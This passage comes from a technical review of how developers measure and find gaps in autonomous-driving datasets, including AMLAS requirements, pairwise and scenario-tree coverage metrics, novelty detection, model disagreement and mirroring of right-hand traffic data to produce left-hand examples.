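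The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), gives more detailed instructions for datasets. It is used to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The method has six stages and results in 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents such a case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. The university's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out the method in full. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues give a more recent account in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), and note that in machine learning, datasets largely take the place of a detailed software specification. An omission in the data is therefore similar to a requirement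 missing from the specification of ordinary software.

In the third stage of AMLAS, developers write four kinds of data requirement. The table defines them, with invented examples for a British service.

| Requirement | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | how closely the data must match the place and vehicle of use | cameras sit where they will sit on the service vehicle, and signs are of British types |
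| Completeness | which conditions the data must span | every road type appears in left-hand traffic, by day and by night |
| Balance | how the examples must be distributed | at least half of the examples of each road type come from left-hand traffic |
| Accuracy | how correct the data and labels must be | the traffic-side label matches the direction in which vehicles travel |

The AMLAS guidance illustrates relevance with an example similar to traffic on the other side of the road. If a pedestrian detector is meant for European roads, its images should include the types of road furniture found in the countries where it will operate. To illustrate balance, the guidance describes a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

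These requirements apply to three separate datasets. Developers train and tune the function on development data, check it on internal test data, and then release it for a final check on verification data they have not seen. The people who collect the verification data try to make the function fail with difficult but realistic conditions. One example in the guidance combines fog, rain, ice and a vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road. A developer who adds recordings of left-hand traffic only to the development data would still have gaps in the internal test data and the verification data.

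Developers then compare each dataset with the requirements, look systematically for gaps and justify any that remain. The safety case depends heavily on these justifications. For example, a developer can justify having no recordings from Britain if the vehicle will never leave the United States. The guidance allows for limits on a dataset due to cost and practicality, but the developer must still explain why the missing data don't make the system unsafe.

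### Counting values, pairs and combinations

The simplest measure is the share of listed values that appear in the data at least once, but it ignores how conditions combine. A dataset could contain every listed value and still show roundabouts only by day and night scenes only on straight roads.

Counting every full combination avoids this problem but soon becomes impractical. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a sign detector with 43 classes of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden), which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show, for instance, that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Occlusion is continuous, so the developer also has to justify dividing it into eight levels.

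Pairwise coverage is a compromise. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) propose a version called the scenario coverage metric in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*. The developer makes a table for every pair of attributes, with one cell for each pair of values, and fills a cell if at least one scenario has both values. Coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the total.

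Their example has three kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), three road surfaces (stone, mud, tarmac) and two road shapes (straight, curvy). The three tables have 9, 6 and 6 cells, 21 in total. A sunny scenario on a straight stone road fills three cells, and a rainy one on a curvy tarmac road fills three more, so coverage is 6/21, or 29%. Adding a cloudy scenario on a curvy mud road raises it to 9/21, or 43%.

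Covering pairs instead of full combinations reduces the number of cells to fill by more as the list of attributes grows. With 20 attributes of four values each, there are 190 pairs of attributes and 3,040 cells, and each scenario fills 190 of them. The same list has about 1.1 trillion full combinations.

The short list for the running example, without the steering-wheel side, has four attributes:

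- traffic side: left, right
- road: straight, roundabout, signalled junction, unsignalled junction
- light: day, night
- weather: dry, rain

This makes 10 values, 36 pairs and 32 full combinations. A dataset that contains every combination in right-hand traffic and nothing in left-hand traffic lacks one value, eight pairs (left with each of the four roads, two light conditions and two kinds of weather) and 16 combinations. The table shows how its scores change as the developer adds left-hand clips or removes the traffic side from the list.

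| Dataset and list | Values | Pairs | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand data only | 9 of 10 (90%) | 28 of 36 (78%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| One left-hand clip added | 10 of 10 (100%) | 31 of 36 (86%) | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| Four well-chosen left-hand clips added | 10 of 10 (100%) | 36 of 36 (100%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| Right-hand data only, traffic side not on the list | 8 of 8 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

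A single clip of a straight British road on a dry day is enough to raise the first score to 100%. Four clips, one for each road type with suitably varied light and weather, raise the score for pairs to 100% too. That dataset would still be inadequate for Britain, because its only example of a left-hand roundabout might be a clip recorded at night in the rain.

Total scores also become less informative as the list of attributes gets longer, because the same missing value lowers them by less. Suppose the developer adds traffic side to the list of 20 attributes with four values each, and the data cover every pair of values except those with left-hand traffic. Single-value coverage is then 81 of 82 (99%) and pairwise coverage is 3,120 of 3,200 (97.5%), although the function has not been trained on any left-hand roads.

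Developers should therefore report the empty cells as well as the total, preferably grouped by value so that readers can quickly see which condition is missing. In the small example, right-hand traffic fills all eight of its pairs and left-hand traffic fills none, while each road type fills five of its six pairs and each light or weather value fills seven of its eight.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because a report can show an empty cell only if the list includes it. Gadd and Martini, in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training*, describe a dataset that shows how easily an attribute can be left out. They drove thousands of kilometres at sites ranging from a Scottish estate with gravel tracks to central London, and compared the sites by appearance, the presence of other road users and driving difficulty. All of the sites are in England and Scotland, so all the traffic drives on the left.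 That is reasonable for a project about unusual sensors and terrain, but a developer who used the same three criteria for a vehicle meant for France would find plenty of variety and could miss that the data contain no traffic driving on the right.

### Trees of scenarios

Some combinations in a table can't happen. A car can't change lanes on a single-lane road, for example, so that cell will stay empty however much the developer records. Schallau and colleagues avoid many such cells by arranging the conditions in a tree, where lane changes appear only on the branch for multi-lane roads. At each branching point, the developer also specifies how many of the options can be true together. A road must be exactly one of the listed types, but the traffic on it can include any mixture of oncoming cars, crossing pedestrians and a vehicle ahead.

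Each path through the tree depends on a logical formula that software can check against a recording. A stretch of driving counts as junction driving if the vehicle's road belongs to a junction in at least 80% of the snapshots. A pedestrian counts as crossing if they are in the vehicle's lane and at most 10 metres ahead at some moment. The combination of conditions that hold determines the scenario's class. Coverage is the share of possible classes that the data contain.

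Schallau and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated runs of five minutes each, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. By treating every vehicle in turn as the one under study, they obtained 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. The analysis took about two hours on one processor core of a laptop chip. Coverage fell sharply as they combined more parts of the tree:

| Part of the tree | Classes found |
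|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Environment and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all environments | over 90% |
| Moving road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and moving road users | 48% |
| Full tree | 26% |

The full tree left 3,702 classes without an example, too many to inspect. Schallau and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of conditions that never occurred together and found only five. One was a yield sign with dense traffic. The three simulated towns had just one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road where dense traffic was unlikely. More hours of driving in the same towns would have added few examples of this pair, but a different map could add them quickly.

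### Checking the recordings against the list

The methods described so far check whether the data contain everything on the list. De Gelder and colleagues also check whether the list describes everything in the data. They proposed one metric for the first check and three for the second, and tried them on HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

Their metric for the ODD uses scenario categories, such as a car cutting in, and tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". Write N(t, c) for the number of scenarios in category c that have tag t. A developer chooses n, the number of examples that each cell needs, and calculates:

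Coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(t, c)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over every combination of tag and category. Examples beyond n add nothing, so a cell with 100,000 examples can't make up for an empty one.

HighD has more than 100,000 vehicles, and de Gelder and colleagues treated each one with a long enough track as the vehicle under study. They found over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories and applied 18 tags, which gives 180 cells. Every cell had at least 10 examples, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, coverage calculated from their counts is about 96.6%, and nine cells fall short. The rarest cell has 12 examples, in which the vehicle under study changed lanes in front of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moved to the right.

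All of these motorways are in Germany, where traffic keeps right, and none of the 18 tags records the traffic side. If de Gelder and colleagues had added tags for left-hand and right-hand traffic, coverage for n = 10 would have fallen from 100% to 95%. Their experiment wasn't about traffic side, but the figures show that the fourth row of the worked example can easily occur with real data.

For the reverse question, the simplest metric is the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario. In HighD, this share was about 75%. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted a category. Adding one category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would raise the share to 100%.

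The two other metrics count road users instead of moments. One is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main role in some scenario, and the other also accounts for the fraction of their time nearby that they spend in such a role. Vehicles directly ahead and within 10 metres were fully covered. Coverage was much lower for vehicles behind, because only one category had a main role for a vehicle that stayed behind. A developer could conclude that the list of categories doesn't adequately cover traffic from the rear.

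High scores on these metrics can also mislead. With two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", every moment belongs to a scenario, but the categories describe almost nothing. False detections raise the scores too. De Gelder and colleagues add that a longer list of categories describes more of the recordings but creates rare categories that are hard to fill.

Comparing the recordings with the list can reveal a category missing from the list only if the recordings contain it. If the list omits left-hand traffic and all the data come from Germany, every moment may fit the list, and the developer won't notice the omission. Developers need other methods to find conditions missing from both the list and the data.

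### Labelling scenes at low cost

All of these counts need a label for every scenario. Traffic side is easy to label because it follows from the recording's position. Interactions between road users, such as a car turning across another's path, take much longer to label. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one scene. At that rate, labeling the paper's 90,000 scenes would take at least 15,000 hours.

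SCOUT is a small network that does this work using features the vehicle's perception system has already calculated. Yildiz and colleagues first fine-tuned a large vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes to label a few frames yes or no for each of 68 types of conflict. They then used that model to label another 80,000 scenes and trained SCOUT to reproduce those labels.

Yildiz and colleagues compared both models' outputs with the reference labels of 2,000 other scenes. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of reported conflicts that were real with the share of real conflicts that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

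| Labeller | F1 score | Time per scene | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 10–15 min | – |
| Large vision-language model | 0.84 | 69.4 s | 42.7 GB |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7.3 s | 1.6 GB |

At that speed, SCOUT could label all 90,000 scenes in about eight days on one graphics card, compared with 72 days for the large model. When Yildiz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 scenes instead of the larger set, its score fell to 0.70, so the large model's labels were useful. SCOUT was weakest on conflicts with turning vehicles, finding 72% of them. Turns are also among the manoeuvres that change most with which side of the road traffic drives on.

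There are two reasons to be cautious about the accuracy figures. First, Yildiz and colleagues call the reference labels human, but a mostly automated tool designed by experts produced them. The F1 score of 0.80 therefore measures agreement with that tool, and both models may have picked up some of its mistakes. Second, two of the large model's figures are hard to reconcile. The model matched the reference exactly in 76.2% of scenes but agreed on only 84.5% of individual labels. If the second figure covers all 68 labels, about two thirds of the labels would have to be wrong, on average, in the scenes that weren't exact matches. That seems unlikely, so the 84.5% figure probably measures something narrower.

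Labelling errors matter most in the empty or rare cells that a coverage check is meant to find. If none of 90,000 scenes contains a certain conflict, but the labeller wrongly reports it in one scene out of a thousand, the empty cell will appear to hold 90 examples. It therefore makes sense to let SCOUT fill the common cells and have a person check the rare ones. Checking 20 scenes takes three to five hours, which is worth spending to avoid overlooking a gap.

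SCOUT also labels only the conflicts on its list, which come from SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving. The categories describe how vehicles move relative to each other, for example head-on or turning across a path, and none records which side of the road traffic drives on. Even a perfect version of SCOUT would therefore miss the gap in the running example unless the developer added the traffic side from the position data. SCOUT could also mislabel scenes from a country with different traffic, because all of its training scenes came from one company's fleet. Yildiz and colleagues don't report how well it labels such scenes.

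### How many examples a cell needs

An empty cell is clear evidence of a gap, but a filled one is much weaker evidence that the data are sufficient. In the running example, eight scenarios can fill all 36 pairs if the developer picks two for each road type, with opposite traffic side, light and weather. Eight clips are far too few to train a driving function. De Gelder and colleagues include n in their metric for this reason, but they leave its value, and the coverage a developer should aim for, to other methods and future work.

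If a function handles n independent test scenarios in a cell without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is about 10% for 30 scenarios and 1% for 300. If the function handled all 12 examples in the rarest HighD cell, its failure rate could still be as high as about 22%. The acceptable failure rate depends on the pass criteria for the test.

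With 300 test scenarios per cell, the 32 full combinations in the running example need 9,600 scenarios, while the 36 pairs need only 2,400, because each scenario counts towards six pairs. The 16,856 combinations in the AMLAS example would need about five million. Few developers can obtain that many, so they have to choose where to require full combinations. Left-hand roundabouts by day and night are a good candidate, because an error there could be severe, but the colour of the car ahead probably isn't one.

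There is no comparable formula for training data, because examples from one cell can reduce the error on another. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, adding American recordings greatly reduced a predictor's error on right U-turns, even though these are rare in right-hand traffic. A function trained on right-hand roundabouts may likewise learn something that applies to left-hand ones, such as that traffic circulates around an island, but it also learns to look for a gap on what is the wrong side in left-hand traffic. The practical approach is to train with increasing numbers of examples in a cell and see where the error on that cell stops falling.

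Whatever number the developer chooses, the examples need to be reasonably independent. The 1,104 hours in the experiment by Schallau and colleagues came from little more than eight hours of simulated traffic, viewed from many vehicles. HighD has over 100,000 vehicles but only six recording locations. Viewing the same traffic from many vehicles is a good way to find rare combinations, but a function learns less from 1,000 views of one roundabout than from 10 views each of 100 roundabouts. A coverage report should therefore give the number of different places, trips and days in each cell, as well as the number of scenarios.

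Independence between training and test data is one of the nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800. Abbaspour and colleagues give two common violations: putting consecutive video frames into different sets, and taking all the data from the same streets. They also describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test sets often cover the same places. Systems that build maps from sensor data scored significantly lower once the researchers separated the sets by location. If a dataset has a single left-hand roundabout, splitting its clips between the training and test sets would fill the cell in both, but the test would mainly show whether the function had memorized that roundabout.

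A value can also be too broad. Light drizzle counts toward the "rain" cell just as a storm does, and all the left-hand traffic in nuScenes and nuPlan comes from Singapore. A developer preparing for Britain could split the left-hand value by country, or require data from at least three countries that drive on the left, so that the function doesn't learn Singapore's road layout as a general rule of left-hand driving.

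Finally, the examples must contain what the training method needs. CROWD has thousands of hours of left-hand traffic but no record of the drivers' actions, so it could fill a cell for training a detector but not the same cell for imitation learning. The input must also show which side of the road traffic drives on, or left-hand examples of an empty, unmarked road will contradict the right-hand ones.

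## Finding missing conditions that no list names

If a condition is missing from both the list and the recordings, a coverage report has no empty cell for it. To find such a condition, developers can keep driving until it turns up, compare new recordings with old ones, compare several models with each other, or look for patterns in a model's errors.

### What more driving can find

If a condition occurs in a share p of all scenes and the scenes are independent, the probability that none of n scenes contains it is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 scenes for a 95% chance of recording at least one example of a condition that occurs in one scene out of 10,000.

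Capturing all of several rare conditions takes more data than capturing one. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data this would take for HighD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. They sorted 9,841 three-second scenes into categories, then added an imaginary new category with frequency p. The table shows how many scenes a dataset would need for a 95% chance of containing all the known categories and the new one.

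| Frequency of the new category | 3/p | With 64 known categories | With 128 | With 253 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Most of the results are fairly close to 3/p. The large exceptions are in the top row, where some known categories were probably rarer than the new one. By the 3/p rule, a category with one scene in 9,841 needs about 29,500 scenes, which nearly matches the 29,986 in the table. The results are all approximate, because Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations when their precision target required trillions. They had also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing left and changing right about equally common, so a category's share of the dataset isn't its share of motorway driving.

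The formula also assumes that scenes are independent, but two scenes recorded half a second apart on one drive show the same street, the same weather and mostly the same vehicles. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes taken from nuPlan at half-second intervals. Its Singapore data contain 179,144 scenes, or about 25 hours of driving. The vehicle is on a roundabout in 287 of them, or less than two and a half minutes. If driving through a roundabout takes ten seconds, the 287 scenes come from about 14 passages, perhaps with several through the same roundabout.

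The number of separate chances to record a condition depends on how long the condition lasts. A cyclist's swerve takes a second or two, so a long drive offers many nearly separate chances to record one. Snow can last all day, so 30,000 scenes from 300 trips give a developer only about 300 chances to record it. With that many trips, the developer can expect to catch only weather that affects at least 1% of them. For junction designs, the number of different places matters more than the number of scenes.

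The chance of finding left-hand traffic depends on how many countries the fleet drives in. If it stays on the American mainland, p is 0 (apart from the short crossover at a diverging diamond), so the chance of missing left-hand traffic, (1 − 0)^n, is 1 however large n becomes. After 30 million independent scenes without left-hand traffic, a developer could say with 95% confidence that it makes up less than one scene in ten million on the fleet's American routes, but that limit would not apply to Britain.

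A developer therefore needs some recordings from elsewhere to find the gap. Cheap dashcam videos, such as the British ones in CROWD, would do, because the developer doesn't need a record of the driver's actions to check whether the scenes differ from the training data.

### Distance to the nearest training example

To make this comparison, a developer can use a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Images with similar content should get similar vectors. If f(x) is the vector of a new image and f(x_i) are the vectors of the training images, the novelty score is the distance to the nearest one:

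d(x) = min_i ‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖

Neither set of images needs labels. The method ranks the new images, and a person then looks at the highest-scoring ones to work out what they have in common.

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a version for vehicles. It uses DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled images, to turn each camera image into 256 vectors, one per patch of 14 × 14 pixels. The system compares these vectors with those from a database of scenes that the vehicle can handle safely. To set the alarm threshold, it scores each image in the database against images from other recorded drives only. Otherwise, the nearest match would usually be a frame from a moment earlier, and the threshold would be far too low.

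A developer can set the threshold so that 5% of familiar scenes exceed it. If a new city contains no unfamiliar conditions, about 5% of its scenes should exceed the threshold too. If 60% do, that suggests a gap in the dataset.

The method also works on descriptions of traffic. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) turns traffic scenes into graphs and the graphs into vectors, then uses the vectors to check whether scenes from the CARLA simulator cover the real ones in Argoverse 2. A developer could use the same approach to check whether existing training data covers recordings from a new country. The paper also shows the closest match for randomly chosen scenes, so a person can check whether a short distance between vectors means similar traffic.

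A typical error is a false alarm about something irrelevant to driving. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a different camera or different image processing is enough to shift the data. British dashcam videos might therefore get high scores only because they come from dashcams. Scoring American dashcam videos as well would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the camera.

### Could a detector miss a change of side?

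The detector can also make the opposite error and give a low score to a scene that is new. Left-hand traffic may be especially prone to this, because a British street looks roughly like the mirror image of a right-hand one. Many image networks train on randomly flipped pictures, which teaches them to produce similar vectors for an image and its reflection. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) lists horizontal flipping as a standard way to vary images in this kind of training. If the vectors were identical, a left-hand street would be as close to the training data as its right-hand reflection, and the detector would score it as familiar.

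*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) measured the similarity between the vector of each of 1,000 ordinary photographs and the vector of its mirror image. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| How the network was trained | Similarity to the mirror image |
|---|---|
| Flips, crops, colour changes and blur | 0.95 |
| Flips and crops only | 0.96 |
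| Colour changes and blur only | 0.63 |
| Recognising labelled objects | 0.92 |
| Untrained | 0.56 |

Networks trained with flips responded almost identically to an image and its reflection. The one trained without flips was almost as sensitive to mirroring as an untrained network, but it was also trained without crops, so flipping may not explain the whole difference.

DINOv2 may have a related weakness. *Chirality in Action* (2025) found that its features don't accurately encode an object's horizontal position, and that they change less when an object moves sideways than when it moves up or down. One variant of the vehicle detector also averages the vectors of all the patches on an object, which probably removes more information about the object's position.

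However, training with flips doesn't necessarily stop a network from recovering left and right. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) further trained an object-recognition network to tell mirrored photographs from originals. The network was right for 80% of Instagram photos, compared with 50% for guessing. But a detector that uses a standard network doesn't get this extra training. The network also relied on cues such as lettering and shirt collars, and its accuracy fell to 59% on a different collection of photos.

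Some newer image encoders do distinguish left from right. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that five models answered between 72% and 93% of left-right questions correctly. Reversing only the encoder's codes for horizontal position, without changing the image, switched the answer in 83% to 96% of the questions selected for that test.

None of these experiments involved a change of traffic side, so the blind spot in driving data is an inference. A detector might also flag London because of its signs and buildings. If the developer then added recordings of Dutch streets with similar brick houses, the alarms could stop even though the data still contained no left-hand traffic.

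A developer can check for the blind spot by scoring mirrored copies of familiar images that are not in the detector's database. If the copies score hardly higher than the originals, the detector is unlikely to notice a change of side. If they do score higher, the cause could still be reversed lettering or the traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave, since Lin and colleagues showed that such traces can reveal a flip. A rise in scores is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of one.

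One remedy is to use a network trained without flips. Another, from *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, is to add a training task of predicting how two altered versions of an image differ, so that the features retain information about flips. A detector that works from the positions of lanes and vehicles avoids the problem, unless it was also trained on mirrored scenes.

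### Looking for new clusters

Clustering sorts similar scenes into groups that nobody has to name in advance. If recordings from a new place form a cluster that contains almost no old scenes, the old data probably lack a condition that those recordings share.

Roßberg and colleagues used a clustering network that takes the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds. An encoder turns these into a vector of 64 numbers and assigns the scene to the nearest entry in a catalogue of preset size. A decoder reconstructs the vehicles' paths from that entry alone, and training reduces the error. The output is a category for each scene and the number of scenes in each category.

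This version can't discover a new cluster, because every scene goes to the nearest existing entry, however far away it is. For example, drivers on German motorways normally overtake by moving left, while British drivers move right. The network would probably put British overtaking in a category for moving right, which in German data mainly contains cars returning to a slower lane, and the category counts wouldn't show the difference.

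To allow for new clusters, a developer could group the old and new scenes together, or flag scenes that are too far from every entry. Reconstruction error can be high even in familiar conditions. With 64 categories, for example, it was 0.41 on training scenes and 4.40 on test scenes from the same motorway dataset. Any error threshold for flagging new conditions should therefore come from familiar scenes that the network did not train on.

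The number of clusters is also hard to choose. With too few, scenes from both traffic sides could end up in the same cluster, and with too many, ordinary variations could look like new conditions. Roßberg and colleagues couldn't use the network's accuracy to choose, because it predicted whether a vehicle would change lanes about equally well with 64, 128 and 253 categories. They conclude that there is still no reliable measure for choosing the number.

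### Disagreement between models

A model's confidence does not reliably show what its training data lack. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that a standard classifier was still overconfident on parts of street images whose DINOv2 vectors were far from those of its training data.

Comparing several models can be more informative, because many driving rules fit the same recordings of right-hand traffic and separately trained models may learn different ones. A developer trains the models on the same data from different random starting points, runs them all on unlabelled recordings, and scores each scene by how much their outputs differ. A person then examines the scenes with the highest scores.

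Suppose five planners choose a position on a British road. Three learned to keep 1.75 metres to the right of the centre, and two learned to follow the lane direction, which puts them 1.75 metres to the left. The standard deviation of their positions is about 1.7 metres, and this disagreement is a clear warning. If all five had learned to keep right, they would agree almost perfectly while driving in the oncoming lane. The method typically fails this way because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

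*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses a group of models in a driving agent to predict what the vehicle will observe next, and describes disagreement among them as a rough indicator of sparse training data. But according to the paper, a hidden vehicle may cause no disagreement if the visible traffic is easy to predict. Similarly, on a straight British road where oncoming cars travel at a steady speed, the models might agree about where those cars will go even if a planner trained on the same data would choose the wrong lane.

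Training several full models takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead uses one encoder with several output heads. Each head predicts a range of future rewards for every possible action, and the disagreement score is the average distance between the heads' predictions. But the shared encoder can hide gaps. If it produces the same vector for a left-hand scene and its right-hand reflection, each head makes the same predictions for both scenes, so the disagreement score is also the same.

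### Checking which road contexts a planner has trained on

Braat and colleagues compare each new scene with the road contexts in a planner's training data. They turn the lanes, crossings and road users near the vehicle into a graph, then search it for nine patterns, such as a straight road, a vehicle ahead or the entrance to a roundabout. The patterns present in a scene define its context. If c(s) training scenes share the context of scene s, and n is the number considered sufficient, the competence score is:

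Competence(s) = min(n, c(s))/n × (1 − Complexity(s))

Complexity ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of other road users. A complex scene needs more training examples than a simple one to get the same score.

They tested the score on AutoBot, the predictor that Feng and colleagues also used. AutoBot trained on data from Singapore and then predicted the vehicle's path in Boston, where traffic drives on the other side of the road. Errors tended to be smaller where competence was higher, but the correlation was only between −0.09 and −0.10, depending on the error measure, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. The share of predictions that ended more than 2 metres off even rose between the lowest scores and the middle ones.

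Braat and colleagues suggest that the graphs or patterns may omit things that affect performance. Traffic side is one omission, since a straight road in Boston counts as covered if the planner trained on enough straight roads in Singapore. If Braat and colleagues had included traffic side in the context, no Boston scene would have had a match, so every score would have been zero. Those scores would have been a useful warning about the move to Boston, but they wouldn't have helped to rank scenes within the city.

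This method mostly counts how many scenes match each of nine listed patterns, but it can also find unlisted conditions because it labels scenes that match no pattern "unknown". These made up about 2% of the scenes in Boston (1,618) and 3% in Singapore (5,457). In one of them, the vehicle appeared to be in a parking lot. Looking through the unknown scenes is a practical way to extend the list, but it would not reveal left-hand traffic on an ordinary street, because such a scene matches "straight road".

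### Finding groups of errors

Slice discovery starts from a model's errors on labelled test data and looks for a property that the failed examples share. It outputs a set of slices with high error rates, preferably described in words.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding conditions in which networks that detect objects in images make more errors. A language model suggests conditions that could make detection difficult, such as a bicycle at night. It suggests more after a vision-language model has described objects from the dataset. The vision-language model then scores how well every object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises, which helps remove conditions that the vision-language model can't recognise reliably.

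The test used more than 12,000 images, including 3,769 from KITTI, the German driving dataset. Experts had defined 21 slices of detection errors for comparison. On average, about 7.3 of the ten objects that the method ranked highest for a slice belonged to that slice, compared with 6.3 for HiBug2, the best earlier method. The method also gave developers much less to read, because it produced 102 slices and HiBug2 produced 3,666. Of the method's slices, 74% were related to one the experts had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

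To create a clean test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' outputs with correct answers for every object outside the expert-defined slices. Performance in ordinary use would probably be lower, because a developer would have to find the slices among many scattered errors.

*CorrectAD* (2025) applies a similar idea to an end-to-end planner. Experts describe the causes of some of the planner's failures, a clustering algorithm groups the descriptions, and a language model summarises each group. Only planned paths that lead to a collision count as failures, so the method would miss a planner that drove along an empty oncoming lane.

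Slice discovery also depends on what the test data contain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistics may not reveal a type of failure that is too rare in the data. Testing a detector only on KITTI can't reveal its errors in left-hand traffic, because KITTI contains no left-hand traffic.

The language model's suggestions are a partial exception, since they can come from general knowledge. It could suggest "oncoming vehicle on the right" even if no image showed one. The method could not confirm that suggestion without examples. Similarly, it could not reach a conclusion about cars almost completely hidden by trees, because there were too few of them. Developers looking for coverage gaps should keep these unconfirmed suggestions and check whether they apply where the vehicle will drive. Those that do can go on the list of attributes, even if the recordings contain no examples.

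## Mirroring existing data

If a developer has recordings from right-hand traffic and needs left-hand traffic, the cheapest option is to mirror the recordings left to right. In a mirrored American scene, oncoming cars pass on the right, roundabouts run clockwise, left turns stay close to the kerb, and bus doors are on the correct side for Britain. The developer doesn't have to record anything new, and most of the existing labels remain usable after a simple change. But the images, geometry, controls and map must all be changed together, and some parts of a driving scene have no valid mirror image.

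### The full transformation

In a coordinate system with its origin at the middle of the vehicle, x pointing forwards, y to the left and z upwards, mirroring changes the sign of y. The other changes to the data follow from this.

| Data | Change |
|---|---|
| Camera images | reverse left to right |
| Optical centre of each camera | move from c to w − c, where w is the image width |
| Left and right cameras | exchange, and reflect their positions and directions |
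| Lidar points, road users, goals, recorded path | replace y with −y |
| Heading and roll | change the sign |
| Steering angle, yaw rate, sideways speed and acceleration | change the sign |
| Forward speed and acceleration, braking, pitch | keep |
| Turn commands, indicators, lane-change labels | exchange left and right |
| Map | replace y with −y, reverse the order of the lanes, exchange each lane's left and right boundaries |
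| Traffic-side label | change from right to left |

The optical centre is the point where the camera's axis meets the image, and it is often slightly off the middle, so mirroring the image should move it. The random-flip code in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.pipelines.transforms_3d*, part of a toolkit for 3D object detection, moves it as shown in the table. In an image 1,600 pixels wide with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, an optical centre at 816 should move to 784. If it stays at 816, an object 50 metres away appears about 1.3 metres to one side of its true position, more than a third of a lane's width.

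In a multi-camera dataset, it is wrong to mirror each image and leave it assigned to the same camera. A mirrored image from the left camera shows what a camera on the right would see, so it belongs with the right camera's data. According to *Towards Cross-View-Consistent Self-Supervised Surround Depth Estimation* (2024), simply flipping the images destroys the geometric relationship between the cameras. The paper's method flips the images, has the network estimate depth, then flips the estimate back. This helps to train a depth network but doesn't produce consistent scenes of left-hand traffic for a planner.

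*Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) mirrored only the centre camera's images, because mirrored side-camera images led to wrong steering corrections. Training with side cameras typically treats a side camera's image as the view from a car that has drifted sideways, and adds a correction to the steering label. A mirrored image from the left camera therefore needs the right camera's correction.

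Mirroring also reverses some angles. A left turn or lean becomes a right one, but a car driving uphill still drives uphill. The software library vision3d therefore changes the sign of yaw and roll in a left-right flip and leaves pitch unchanged.

If an object's orientation is a full 3D rotation matrix R, multiplying it once by a reflection matrix M gives a matrix that is no longer a rotation. Reflecting it on both sides, as MRM, gives a valid rotation again. In *3DRot*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a network that detects furniture in photographs with and without such a correction. The network estimated the vertical axis to within 5° for 78% of objects without flipping, 27% with naive flipping and 79% with corrected flipping. The average overlap between the predicted and true boxes was almost the same in all three cases, so that score alone would not have revealed the fault.

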